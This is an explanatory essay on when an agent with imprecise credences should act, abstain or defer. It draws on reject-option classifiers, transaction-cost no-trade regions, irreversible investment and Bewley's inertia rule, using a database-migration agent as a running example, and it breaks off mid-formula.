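# When an AI agent with imprecise credences should abstain rather than act

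## Credences as sets of probabilities, and the choice to act, abstain or ask

Imprecise probability models represent an agent's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and engineers use them when data are scarce or conflicting. These models create a difficulty that ordinary probability theory does not have, because an action can look good under some distributions in the set and bad under others, and the agent still has to do something, even if that is only leaving things as they are. Theorists disagree about whether there is a principled point at which such an agent should hold back or ask someone.

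Suppose a software agent manages a company's database and can migrate the data to a new system. The migration loads the data from a backup and wipes the old copy. If the backup is sound, migrating has a utility of +10, where utility is decision theory's measure of how good an outcome is. If the backup is corrupt, the data are lost and the utility is −40. If the agent does nothing, the old system keeps running and the utility is 0.

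### One credence, one threshold

A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational agent has exactly one credence in each proposition and updates it by conditionalisation. After learning E, the agent's credence in X becomes p(X and E)/p(E), where p gives its credences before learning E. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

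Write p for the credence that the backup is sound. Then

expected utility of migrating = 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40,

which is greater than 0 only when p exceeds 40/(10 + 40) = 0.8. At a credence of 0.85 migrating is worth +2.5 and the agent goes ahead. At 0.75 it is worth −2.5 and the agent leaves the database alone, although it thinks the backup three times as likely to be sound as corrupt. Nothing here requires a set of probabilities or a special taste for caution. The losses are four times the gains, and ordinary expected utility does the rest.

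### The default

The threshold of 0.8 assumes that doing nothing has utility zero. More generally, let d be the utility of the default, which is whatever happens when the agent does nothing. Migrating is then better only if 50p − 40 > d, so the threshold is (40 + d)/50. If the old server is slow and expensive and keeping it has utility −10, the threshold falls to 0.6. If an engineer will do the migration safely next week and waiting has utility +6, the threshold rises to 0.92.

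The default can also be a gamble. Suppose the old disk is certain to fail tonight. If the backup is sound, the company can restore its data and ends up at 0 without migrating, or at 10 if the agent migrates now. If the backup is corrupt, the company loses everything, −40, either way. The agent should therefore migrate at any credence above zero that the backup is sound. An instruction like "do nothing unless you are 80 per cent sure" is not justified until someone has worked out what doing nothing leads to. From here on, the default is the safe one, worth 0.

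### Chow's reject option

Engineers know this threshold from pattern recognition. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) reports that Chow and Hellman both studied classifiers that could decline to answer as early as 1970. In the simplest version, a correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of c, which is between 0 and 1. If the classifier answers, it should give the most likely label, and its expected loss is the probability that this label is wrong. Chow's rule is to reject when that probability is greater than c.

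*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two labels, which is to predict "positive" if its probability is above 1 − c, predict "negative" if it is below c, and reject in between. With c = 0.2, the upper threshold is 0.8, as in the migration, because the losses in the two problems match once they are put on the same scale. Compared with the best outcome of the migration, success falls short by 0, doing nothing by 10 and data loss by 50. Dividing by 50 gives losses of 0, 0.2 and 1, which are those in Chow's problem with c = 0.2. The problems differ only at low probabilities. A classifier that is nearly certain the backup is corrupt can predict "negative", but the migration agent has no second action to take, so it abstains whenever the probability is below 0.8.

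The cost c plays the same role as the default. Hendrickx and colleagues assign a cost to correct predictions, rejections and errors, and all three costs must be set before the threshold can be calculated. They also note that a classifier that answers only its easiest cases can be very accurate on those and still be inadequate for practical use. Evaluators therefore look at coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, together with accuracy.

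Chow's rule is still the standard of optimality in this field. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), for example, justifies another method by proving that it can reproduce the rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, and that in practice nobody knows them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, but still uses a single probability for each label.

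Imprecision often makes no difference to the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that when c = 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8, and it doesn't matter whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96. The migration agent could therefore have a wide range of probabilities for the backup and still decide easily, provided the whole range lay on one side of the threshold.

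### Sets of credences

Suppose an agent's evidence does not support a single probability that a backup is sound. The agent has a checksum for part of the backup, a log with a gap in it, and the software vendor's success rate at other companies. This evidence supports a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, but no particular figure in that range. The agent's credal set is the set of probability distributions that its evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens this set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion, and on the usual account the agent responds to new evidence by updating each member separately by conditionalisation.

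An option's lower expectation is the smallest expected utility it has anywhere in the credal set, and its upper expectation is the largest. The expected utility of migrating, 50p − 40, rises with p, so its lower expectation is −5, at p = 0.7, and its upper expectation is +5, at p = 0.9. Doing nothing has a lower and an upper expectation of 0.

Imprecise credences cause more trouble when an agent has more options. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One of the bets pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails is best if the probability of heads is below 2/5, the mixed bet is best between 2/5 and 2/3, and the bet on heads is best above 2/3. Each bet is therefore best for some probabilities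 in the interval. To maximise expected utility, the agent has to pick a single probability first, and that arbitrary pick determines which bet it takes.

Levi's *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* distinguishes this condition from poor self-knowledge, with which it is easily confused. An agent may have a definite credence, say 0.83, that it or its designers can measure only roughly. There is then a right choice given that credence, and the problem is to find out which. Levi is interested in agents whose probability judgement is itself indeterminate, so that no better measurement would reveal an exact credence.

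### Why be imprecise?

The main argument for credal sets is that a single number cannot show how much evidence lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher James Joyce, distinguishes the balance of the evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). Someone who has watched a fair coin land a hundred times and someone who holds a coin of completely unknown bias may both give heads a credence of 0.5, though the first has weighty evidence and the second has none. A credal set records the difference, with {0.5} for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second. It also allows an agent to refuse both sides of a bet. A precise agent that values one side at e values the other at −e, so it finds at least one side acceptable at any odds. Some evidence is also too odd to suggest any number. In Adam Elga's much-quoted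 example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is how probable it is that the next item will be toothpaste.

Precise Bayesians can reasonably reply that the weight of evidence already shows up in how much new evidence moves a credence. One more toss hardly moves the credence about the familiar coin but moves the credence about the other coin a good deal. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, adds that the interval is as arbitrary as the number it replaces. If no evidence could single out 0.8, what evidence singles out [0.2, 0.8] over [0.2, 0.80001]? The defender of sets can reply that the edges are blurred, and give the probabilities near the edge less weight than those in the middle. But Carr argues that these weights are just the agent's credences about which credences its evidence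 supports. So the agent may as well have one precise credence in the proposition, together with uncertainty about whether that credence is the rational one. On the most conservative version of this view, the agent acts on its credence in the proposition and ignores the second-order doubt.

Carr's complaint about endpoints applies to the migration as much as to the jellyfish. No procedure derives 0.7 and 0.9 from a checksum and an incomplete log, and a slightly different interval might have done as well. A precise credence always gives the agent a verdict, but in a case like this the verdict depends on the credence's exact value, which is the feature of the agent's beliefs that the evidence supports least. If the agent weights the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 evenly, the average is exactly 0.8, where migrating and doing nothing tie. If it tilts the weights slightly upward, it migrates. If it instead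 chooses the maximum-entropy distribution in the set, which is the most noncommittal, its credence is 0.7, the value nearest to one half, and it abstains. Carr deliberately offers no recipe for choosing among precise credences when the evidence is unclear.

Elga draws the opposite conclusion from his own example, holding in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that perfectly rational agents have precise credences. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) summarises this line of argument as the claim that no plausible rule determines which actions an imprecise credence permits and which it forbids. Because this objection concerns action more than evidence, defenders of credal sets cannot answer it by describing the evidence more carefully.

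### Four ways of holding back

"The agent wasn't sure, so it held off" can describe several things. An agent abstains when it takes none of the proposed actions and leaves the default in place. It defers when it passes the decision to a person or another system, which carries some penalty. When it gathers evidence, for instance by running a test restore of the backup, it keeps the decision but changes its credal set before deciding. Suspending judgement is a state of belief, not an act.

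Work on the reject option tends to treat abstaining and asking as the same choice. Hendrickx and colleagues use one symbol for rejection, with one cost, whether the case goes unanswered or moves on to a human expert. That is acceptable for a classifier, but the difference is large for the migration agent, because abstaining yields 0, while asking takes an engineer's time and may still end in a migration.

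Suspension of judgement comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a measure of how far the evidence fails to support either a proposition or its negation. The measure is 1 minus the sum of the lower probability that the proposition is true and the lower probability that it is false. For the backup, these lower probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, so the measure is 0.2, the width of the interval. It is always 0 for an agent with precise credences. But the width is a poor guide to how much evidence there is, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave the interval wide.

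Suspending judgement and abstaining can occur separately. The agent with a precise credence of 0.75 abstains without suspending judgement. An agent with the credal set [0.82, 0.95] has not settled on a probability, but migrating is worth at least +1 under every member of its set, so it has no reason to hesitate.

### Where a set could make a difference

An agent with a precise credence also abstains whenever that credence is below 0.8, so recommending caution when the stakes are lopsided is no reason to prefer a theory of imprecise credences. The theory has to imply something about the agent with the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 that would not follow from any single credence.

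One possible way to tell whether an agent finds two options equally good or cannot compare them is to improve one slightly. A precise agent at exactly 0.8 is indifferent between migrating and doing nothing. If the reward for success rises from 10 to 11, migrating is worth +0.8, and the agent migrates. For the agent with the interval, the same change moves the value of migrating from between −5 and +5 to between −4.3 and +5.9. Some probabilities in its credal set still favor migrating, and others still favor doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the mark that distinguishes the two cases, since a slight improvement settles the choice only when the agent finds the options equally good.

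But disagreement among the probabilities in the set is not enough to justify abstaining. If the agent may choose an option only when every probability in the set favors it, the agent cannot choose the migration, which has an expected loss of 5 at a credence of 0.7. It cannot choose to do nothing either, because that forgoes an expected gain of 5 at 0.9. The agent needs a further rule to decide, which could either judge each option by its worst expectation or only list the permissible options.

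## No-trade regions that come from the cost of trading

Transaction costs can also give an agent with precise credences good reason to leave things as they are. Economists have worked this out most fully for investors who pay a fee or a bid-ask spread on every trade. Such an investor has a no-trade region, a range of prices or holdings in which the best choice is not to trade. The resulting behavior looks much like the hesitation of an agent with a credal set, but a single probability distribution is enough to produce it.

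### One period

Suppose an investor splits some wealth between a safe asset and a stock and then holds both for a year. Let w be the share of wealth in the stock, e the stock's expected return in excess of the safe rate, σ² the variance of its return, and γ the investor's aversion to risk. Without trading costs the investor maximises

ew − (γσ²/2)w²,

which is the expected gain less a penalty for risk. A little more stock adds value at the rate e − γσ²w. This rate falls as the holding grows and reaches zero at the target, w = e/γσ².

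Now suppose each dollar of stock bought or sold costs θ. Buying is worthwhile only while e − γσ²w is greater than θ, and selling only while it is less than −θ. In between, neither is worth its cost, so the investor does not trade while

(e − θ)/γσ² ≤ w ≤ (e + θ)/γσ².

In *Multiple Priors and No-Transaction Region*, Kozhan derives bounds of this kind for an investor with exponential utility and normally distributed returns. For such an investor, the formula above ranks portfolios exactly as expected utility does. Kozhan's model allows for many probability distributions, and these bounds apply when there is only one. The exact version replaces θ with θ(1 + r), where r is the safe rate, because the money spent on the cost would have earned interest.

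If e = 4%, θ = 1% and γσ² = 0.08, which fits a stock with 20% volatility and an investor with a risk aversion of 2, the target is 0.5 and the no-trade region runs from 0.375 to 0.625. An investor who starts with 30% in the stock buys until the share is 37.5% and then stops. Continuing to 50% would gain the equivalent of 0.0625% of wealth but cost 0.125%.

The same inequality gives thresholds for the expected return e. An investor who owns no stock buys if e is above 1% and sells short if it is below −1%. An investor with half their wealth in the stock buys more only if e is above 5% and sells only if it is below 3%. At an expected return of 2%, the first investor buys and the second sells, although they agree about the stock and have the same attitude to risk.

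### Trading over time

Real investors can trade repeatedly. In the model that Robert Merton published around 1970, trading is free and the best policy is to keep a constant share of wealth in the stock. Because prices move constantly, the investor must trade constantly to maintain that share, which implies an infinite volume of trade over any period, as Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe (2012) point out in *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs*. Magill and Constantinides added proportional trading costs in 1976 and argued, without a full proof, that the investor should not trade while the holding stays within an interval. Davis and Norman proved this in 1990 for an investor who lives off the portfolio indefinitely, and Shreve and Soner (1994), in *Optimal Investment and Consumption with Transaction Costs*, extended the proof to more cases.

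The condition for not trading resembles the one-period condition. Buying a dollar of stock costs 1 + θ dollars of the safe asset, and selling one brings in 1 − θ. The investor therefore does nothing as long as an extra dollar of stock is worth between 1 − θ and 1 + θ extra dollars of the safe asset, taking into account everything the investor will do later. When the holding reaches an edge of the no-trade region, the best policy is to make the smallest trade that keeps it inside. Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, derive both results and explain the region's width as a balance between two losses.

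Let Δ be the half-width. A wide region lets the holding stray from the target. The investor's expected utility is flat near its peak, like the top of a hill, so the loss from straying grows with Δ². A narrow region makes the investor trade often, because a holding that wanders at random keeps running into the edges, and the amount of trading is proportional to 1/Δ. The total loss is

C₁Δ² + C₂θ/Δ,

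where C₁ and C₂ depend on the investor and the market. The loss is smallest when Δ³ = C₂θ/2C₁. The half-width therefore grows with the cube root of the cost, and the loss that remains grows with the cost to the power 2/3. *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) traces the cube-root argument to Rogers, and *Asymptotic analysis for Merton's problem with transaction costs in power utility case* (2013) proves that, for small costs, a power series in the cube root of the cost gives the edges of the region.

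The constants are known when the stock has a constant expected return and volatility and the investor has constant relative risk aversion, so that the preferred share of stock does not depend on wealth. Write m for the target share e/γσ². Muhle-Karbe and colleagues then give

Δ ≈ [(3θ/2γ) · m²(1 − m)²]^(1/3).

Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe's version of this formula has a 4 in place of the 2 only because they measure the cost by the whole bid-ask spread, which is 2θ. They credit the result to Janeček and Shreve (2004). For the investor above, with m = 0.5, γ = 2 and a cost of 1%, the half-width is 7.8 percentage points, so the share of stock can drift between about 42% and 58%.

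A small cost produces a wide band because small deviations do little harm. Being 5 points away from the target is as bad for this investor as losing 0.01% of wealth a year. Correcting the deviation costs 0.05% of wealth, which takes five years to earn back, and in that time price changes may well have moved the holding back without a trade. The table compares the two half-widths as the cost falls. Its last column gives the average time the holding takes to move from the target to an edge, given that price changes shift this investor's share of stock by about 5 points in a typical year.

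| Cost per dollar traded | Half-width, one-year investor | Half-width, continuous trading | Time from target to edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 points | 7.8 points | 2.4 years |
| 0.1% | 1.25 points | 3.6 points | 6 months |
| 0.01% | 0.125 points | 1.7 points | 6 weeks |

When trading costs 1%, the continuous trader's band is narrower than the one-year band, because each trade has more than a year to recover its cost. When trading costs 0.01%, the continuous trader's band is thirteen times as wide as the one-year band, because new price movements will undo most corrections within weeks. Reducing the cost by a factor of 100 narrows the one-year band by the same factor, but narrows the continuous band by a factor of less than five.

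This investor loses little by keeping to the wide band. By the formulas of Muhle-Karbe and colleagues, the 1% cost lowers the investor's welfare as much as losing 0.024 percentage points a year of safe return would, while being able to own the stock is worth a full percentage point. Shreve and Soner find that the extra return needed to compensate an investor for a small cost grows with the cost to the power 2/3. A tenfold cut in the cost therefore reduces the loss by a factor of only 4.6, and the loss per unit of cost grows without limit as the cost approaches zero.

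### Fixed fees and other kinds of cost

If the broker charges a fixed fee per trade, a large trade costs no more than a small one. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (Altarovici, Muhle-Karbe and Soner, 2013) shows that when the fee is small, the investor should still wait for the holding to reach an edge, but should then trade all the way back to the target. The holding takes a time proportional to Δ² to reach an edge, so the number of trades is proportional to 1/Δ², and the width that balances the fees against the loss from being off target grows with the fourth root of the fee.

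With a fixed fee, the no-trade region also depends on the investor's wealth. With typical market figures and a target of 52%, a $1 fee gives a region from 45% to 59% for someone with $5,000, and from 49% to 55% for someone with $100,000. The fee has the same effect as a proportional cost of 2.3% for the first investor and 0.24% for the second. An investor who pays both a fixed fee and a proportional cost trades to a point somewhere between the edge of the region and the target.

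Not every trading cost creates a no-trade region. If the cost grows with the square of the size of the trade, very small trades are almost free, and Muhle-Karbe and colleagues report that the investor then always trades toward the target at a limited rate. A no-trade region therefore requires that even the first small trade cost more than it can gain.

Trading costs can also lead an investor to take more risk. *Goal-based portfolio selection with fixed transaction costs* (2025) studies investors saving for particular goals and finds a no-trade region that is not symmetric around the target. At some levels of wealth, an investor with a large bank balance should put everything into the stock, which is riskier than the best policy without costs.

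### Waiting before an irreversible act

An investor who has bought too much stock can sell it again at a small loss. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm considering an irreversible investment in a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

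If the firm builds now, it gains $300, because the expected income is worth $1,100 today. It can also wait a year and build only if the price has gone up, in which case the factory would be worth $1,650 and the gain would be $850. A one-half chance of that gain is worth $386 today, so waiting is better by $86, even though building now satisfies the textbook rule of going ahead with any project that is worth more than it costs.

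The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the firm learns. If it waited a year and then built without looking at the price, its expected gain would be worth $273 today, $27 less than if it built now. Being able to cancel if the price falls adds $114. Pindyck notes that a firm that must build now or never should build now, since it has no option to preserve. The firm should also build now if the factory costs less than $642, because the income lost by waiting then outweighs the value of the information. A firm that can wait should therefore build now only if the factory is worth more than about 1.7 times its cost.

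Arrow and Fisher reached the same conclusion in 1974 about land that a government could either preserve or permanently develop. Fisher (1997) proves in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this model is formally equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's later one. In both models, the option value is the expected value of making the best choice after learning the facts, minus the value of the choice that looks best on average beforehand. This difference is never negative, whatever the decision maker's attitude to risk. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more as the conditions for this kind of value.

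The migration from the previous section meets all three if more information is coming. Suppose an overnight check will reveal whether the backup is sound, and waiting for it reduces utility by 1 unit. If the agent's credence that the backup is sound is p, migrating now is worth 50p − 40 and waiting is worth 10p − 1, because the agent will migrate tomorrow only if the backup is sound. Migrating now is better only if p is above 0.975. At a credence of 0.85, migrating now is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 7.5. The prospect of the check raises the threshold for migrating now from 0.8 to 0.975, with no change in the stakes and no imprecision in the credence.

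Many actions can be reversed, but doing so is expensive. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studies a firm that can enter a market, leave it and enter again, paying each time. The firm enters when the price rises to one trigger and leaves when it falls to a lower one. Suppose running costs are $10 a unit, interest on the cost of entering is $1 a unit, and interest on the cost of leaving is $0.50 a unit. The firm then enters only at some price above $11 and leaves only at some price below $9.50. It waits for these more extreme prices because the price might soon reverse. Between the two triggers, the firm stays as it is, whether active or idle. Dixit finds that the gap between them is significant even when switching costs are small. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, uses approximate formulas to explain why slight irreversibility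 can matter so much.

### From investors to AI agents

An agent routes a company's traffic through one of two providers, A and B. B is better than A by 10 if B is reliable and worse by 10 if it isn't. If switching were free, the agent would use B whenever its credence that B is reliable was above 0.5. If each switch costs 2, an agent now using A should move to B only at a credence above 0.6, and an agent now using B should go back only at a credence below 0.4. The threshold therefore depends on which provider the agent is using now. Chow's rule for classifiers can also have two thresholds, but they don't depend on what the classifier did last.

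This much carries over from the investor to the agent. Someone monitoring two copies of the agent may find that they have the same credence of 0.5 but use different providers, and neither is making a mistake. The width of the range of credences in which a copy keeps its current provider depends on the cost of switching, which engineers can often estimate from downtime and staff hours.

The cube-root formula is much harder to transfer. It applies to a position that the agent can adjust by small amounts, where the best value lies between the extremes and small deviations from it lose very little. An agent deciding whether to send an email has no intermediate position, so it can't "trade to the nearest edge". A staged rollout, in which the agent moves 5% of the customers first, is closer to a portfolio. Dixit's pair of triggers is a better model for a yes-or-no action that can be undone with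 some loss, and Pindyck's factory is a better model for one that can't be undone.

Another difference is that the investor in these models knows how returns behave. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues also treat a stock whose expected return rises and falls over time, and find that trading costs then hurt the investor far more, because the investor has to keep reacting. But even that investor knows the exact random process behind the changes, while an agent migrating an unfamiliar database has no comparable knowledge.

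Adding a cost also doesn't resolve the indecision caused by an interval of credences. If migrating takes an extra unit of utility in staff time, it is worth 50p − 41, and an agent with a precise credence should migrate when that credence is above 0.82 instead of 0.8. For the agent whose credal set runs from 0.7 to 0.9, migrating is now worth somewhere between −6 and +4, so it is still undecided whether migrating is better than not migrating. If trading or migrating were free, the cost-based region would shrink to a point, and any remaining inaction would need another explanation.

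### Inaction in learned trading policies

Many trading programs learn when to trade by trial and error instead of calculating a no-trade region. Such a program may not trade because the costs are too high, because it lacks information, or because it learned badly. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, then froze the policies and examined the cases where they didn't trade.

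Zeng and colleagues run their main experiments in a simulated market where a hidden signal partly predicts the next return. At each step a policy can be long, short or out of the market, and it pays for every change. A full one-unit change costs 1.5 times the average size of the predictable return, so a weak signal is not worth trading on. In the central test, 50 policies receive only the current reading of the signal, with noise as large as the signal itself. Zeng and colleagues compare them with a reference policy that uses the whole history of readings, which they compute by dynamic programming. They label a policy falsely inactive if it almost always keeps its position unchanged in situations that account for more than a tenth of what the reference policy would gain by trading.

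By that standard, 49 of the 50 policies were falsely inactive. But the reference policy uses information that they lack. When the researchers averaged its valuations over all the histories that lead to the same current reading, the count fell to 38. So some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable given the information available to the policies, though most of the policies still failed.

The researchers then changed a single decision from "hold" to the recommended trade and let the original policy continue afterwards. Weighted by the size of the supposedly missed gain, 99.3% of these trades turned out worse than holding. A trade's value depends on the decisions that follow it, and a policy that rarely trades will probably keep its new position long after the signal has faded. Holding was therefore the better choice if the policy stayed the same, but the policy itself could be improved. Replacing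 the whole policy with a rule based on the averaged valuations increased reward in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.245 per step.

A filtered estimate of the signal helped more than extra raw readings did. Policies that received the last eight raw readings were falsely inactive less often (38 of 50) than those that received one, but they missed just as much gain in total. Policies that received a Kalman filter's estimate, which combines all past readings in the statistically best way, were falsely inactive in 23 cases and missed about half as much. They traded more than the policies with a single raw reading and still earned more after costs. Missing information does not explain all of the false inactivity, because 11 of a separate set of 50 policies that saw the signal perfectly were also falsely inactive.

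In the last experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained 50 policies on real minute-by-minute Bitcoin data from 2021 to 2023 and added a hand-written rule to override their inaction. When a policy was almost certain to hold its position and the imbalance between buyers and sellers was strong, the rule took the side the imbalance favored and kept that position for an hour. They chose the rule's settings using 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data, where it raised the average daily result by 135 basis points (1.35 percentage points) and improved 46 of the 50 policies.

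But the trades themselves were slightly worse. Before costs, the daily result fell by about 4 basis points, while trading costs fell by 139. The rule was meant to make passive policies act, yet nearly all of its benefit came from lower trading costs. The test does not separate the effect of entering on the imbalance signal from the effect of having to hold for an hour. Zeng and colleagues add that the improvement is only relative to the original policies and does not show that the modified ones made money, whereas staying out of the market earns exactly zero.

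## No-trade regions that come from imprecise beliefs

An investor with a credal set may decline to trade even when trading is free. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if event H happens and nothing otherwise, and the evidence supports any probability of H from 0.3 to 0.7. The investor owns no tickets and judges every position by its lower expectation. Buying a ticket at price q has a lower expectation of 0.3 − q, which is positive only if q is below 0.3. Selling a ticket short means receiving q now and paying 1 if H happens. Its lower expectation is q − 0.7, which is positive only if q is above 0.7. At any price between 0.3 and 0.7, both trades have a negative lower expectation and doing nothing is worth 0, so the investor does nothing.

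The idea comes from Dow and Werlang (1992), who describe beliefs with non-additive probabilities in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*. Under such beliefs, the probabilities of an event and its negation can add up to less than 1. For the ticket these are 0.3 and 0.3, and the missing 0.4 is the width of the interval. Dow and Werlang show that an investor with such beliefs neither buys nor sells short over a range of prices, and that the range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty. An investor with a single probability abstains at exactly one price. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because the penalty for risk grows with the square of the position, so a small enough trade is worth making if the price is even slightly favorable.

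*Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (Anthropelos and Schneider, 2022) gives a formula for the range of no-trade prices when the credal set contains every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution. The range is the expected payoff plus or minus a multiple of the payoff's standard deviation. For a ticket with a reference probability of 0.5, the standard deviation is also 0.5, so a multiple of 0.4 again gives the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

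The investor may also give some weight to the best case. With a weight of 0.75 on the worst case and 0.25 on the best, the no-trade range for the ticket shrinks to 0.4–0.6, and with equal weights it shrinks to the single price 0.5. The width of the range therefore depends on both the evidence and how pessimistic the investor chooses to be.

### What the investor already holds

So far the investor has started with no tickets. Suppose instead that the investor owns one and the price is 0.5. Keeping the ticket has a lower expectation of 0.3, while selling it brings in 0.5 for certain, so the worst-case investor sells, and would do so at any price above 0.3. An investor who has promised to pay someone 1 if H happens will buy a ticket at any price below 0.7, because the ticket pays exactly what the investor would owe.

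At a price of 0.5, then, all three investors end up with a position whose payoff doesn't depend on H, and only the one who started there doesn't trade. Calling this a reluctance to act would be misleading, since the other two trade at once. Anthropelos and Schneider similarly find that investors who already have a random endowment show less inertia. *Ambiguous Information, Portfolio Inertia, and Excess Volatility* (Illeditsch, 2011) studies investors who receive news that is hard to relate to a company's prospects. Their wish to hedge against this ambiguity can stop them from reacting to price changes after surprising news, even though trading is free.

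### Bewley's inertia rule

A different rule makes all three investors stay where they are. *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options, and adds that the agent leaves the status quo only for an option it prefers. Bewley meant this to make rigorous the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. An agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in the credal set. For the owner of the ticket, selling at 0.5 has an expected gain of 0.5 − p, where p is the probability of H. This gain ranges from −0.2 to +0.2 across the credal set, so the owner keeps the ticket. The investor with no ticket does not buy one, and the investor who made the promise does not cover it.

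Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, use a formula that makes the contrast with worst-case choice clear. Let x be the new option and d the default. An agent that follows the inertia rule looks at

the smallest value, over the credal set, of the expected utility of x minus the expected utility of d,

and switches only if this is positive. A worst-case agent compares the lower expectation of x with the lower expectation of d, and these may come from two different distributions. For the ticket owner, the worst case for keeping is p = 0.3 and the worst case for selling is p = 0.7, when the ticket was worth more than the price.

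If the default has the same utility under every distribution, the two rules agree on whether to depart from it. In the database example, the default is worth 0 and migrating might be worth −5, so the agent with credences from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the database alone under either rule.

Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, reverses Bewley's derivation. Ortoleva starts from people's known tendency to favor what they already have and proves that, given some further axioms, an agent with this bias behaves as if it had a set of distributions and left the status quo only when leaving had higher expected utility under every one. Ortoleva also cites an experiment in which people who were given a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it when they could exchange it for one with known odds. A worst-case agent would usually have exchanged it, so the experiment supports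 inertia as a description of people. It is much weaker evidence that an agent ought to behave this way, because Ortoleva's starting point is a bias.

### Markets where people do not trade

When many people follow the inertia rule, they may fail to make trades that would benefit all of them if they shared a single credence. Suppose one farmer earns 3 in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and another earns 1 in a wet year and 3 in a dry year. Both are risk averse, with utility equal to the logarithm of income. If both have a credence of 0.5 in a wet year, they should pool their income and take 2 each whatever the weather.

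If both farmers instead have a credal set in which the probability of a wet year ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, both still prefer full pooling to no trade under every distribution in the set. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, the first farmer rejects full pooling, because at 0.7 the unpooled income has an expected utility of 0.77 and a sure income of 2 has a utility of only 0.69. Both would still accept a smaller exchange, in which the first gives up 0.25 in wet years and receives 0.25 in dry ones. Trade stops once the range widens to 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the first farmer demands at least 1.33 units of dry-year income for each unit of wet-year income, and the second will give at most 0.75.

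Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, study an economy of people with Bewley's preferences and give conditions under which some assets go untraded. They find that many prices and allocations can be in equilibrium, whatever people own at the start. But equilibria change continuously with the amount of uncertainty, so a standard model with single probabilities remains a good approximation when the credal sets are small.

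Dana and Riedel extend this work to economies that last for many periods. In one of their examples, total income is certain, as it is for the two farmers. Everyone always insures against risks with known probabilities. With little ambiguity, everyone can also insure fully against events with unknown probabilities. Above a critical level of ambiguity, full insurance is no longer acceptable, and there is an equilibrium with no trade in assets that depend on those events. By contrast, earlier results that Dana and Riedel recall show that worst-case agents still insure fully if they share at least one distribution. The two farmers would do so even with the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, because pooling makes their income independent of the weather.

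In *Liquidity and valuation in an uncertain world*, Easley and O'Hara (2010) apply Bewley's theory to the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when dealers quoted buying and selling prices for many assets but hardly anyone traded them. They argue that such quotes are a poor guide to an asset's fair value. This is a reasonable consequence of the theory, since at any price inside the no-trade region, neither buying nor selling is better than not trading under every credence in the set.

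The lack of trade also depends on people's incomes being fixed before they trade. In *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018), farmers can first choose how to use their land. One may invest in irrigation and another may not, even if they have the same land, tastes and beliefs, because neither plan is better under every distribution. They can then turn wet-year income into dry-year income at different rates, so they may gain by trading with each other. An analyst who took their incomes as given would miss this possibility.

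### Imprecise beliefs together with trading costs

Kozhan combines a credal set with proportional trading costs for a worst-case investor. In the notation used earlier for the one-year investor, w is the share of wealth in the stock, e the expected excess return, γσ² the penalty for risk and θ the cost per dollar traded. Suppose now that the evidence only places e between e_min and e_max, and that the investor starts with a share w₀. The investor chooses w to maximise the smallest value of

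ew − (γσ²/2)w² − θ|w − w₀|.

An investor who owns stock loses most if the return is low, so the worst case for any positive w is e_min. An investor who is short loses most if the return is high, so the worst case for any negative w is e_max. At w = 0, e makes no difference.

While the share is positive, the investor therefore behaves as if the return were known to be e_min, and the edges of the no-trade region are

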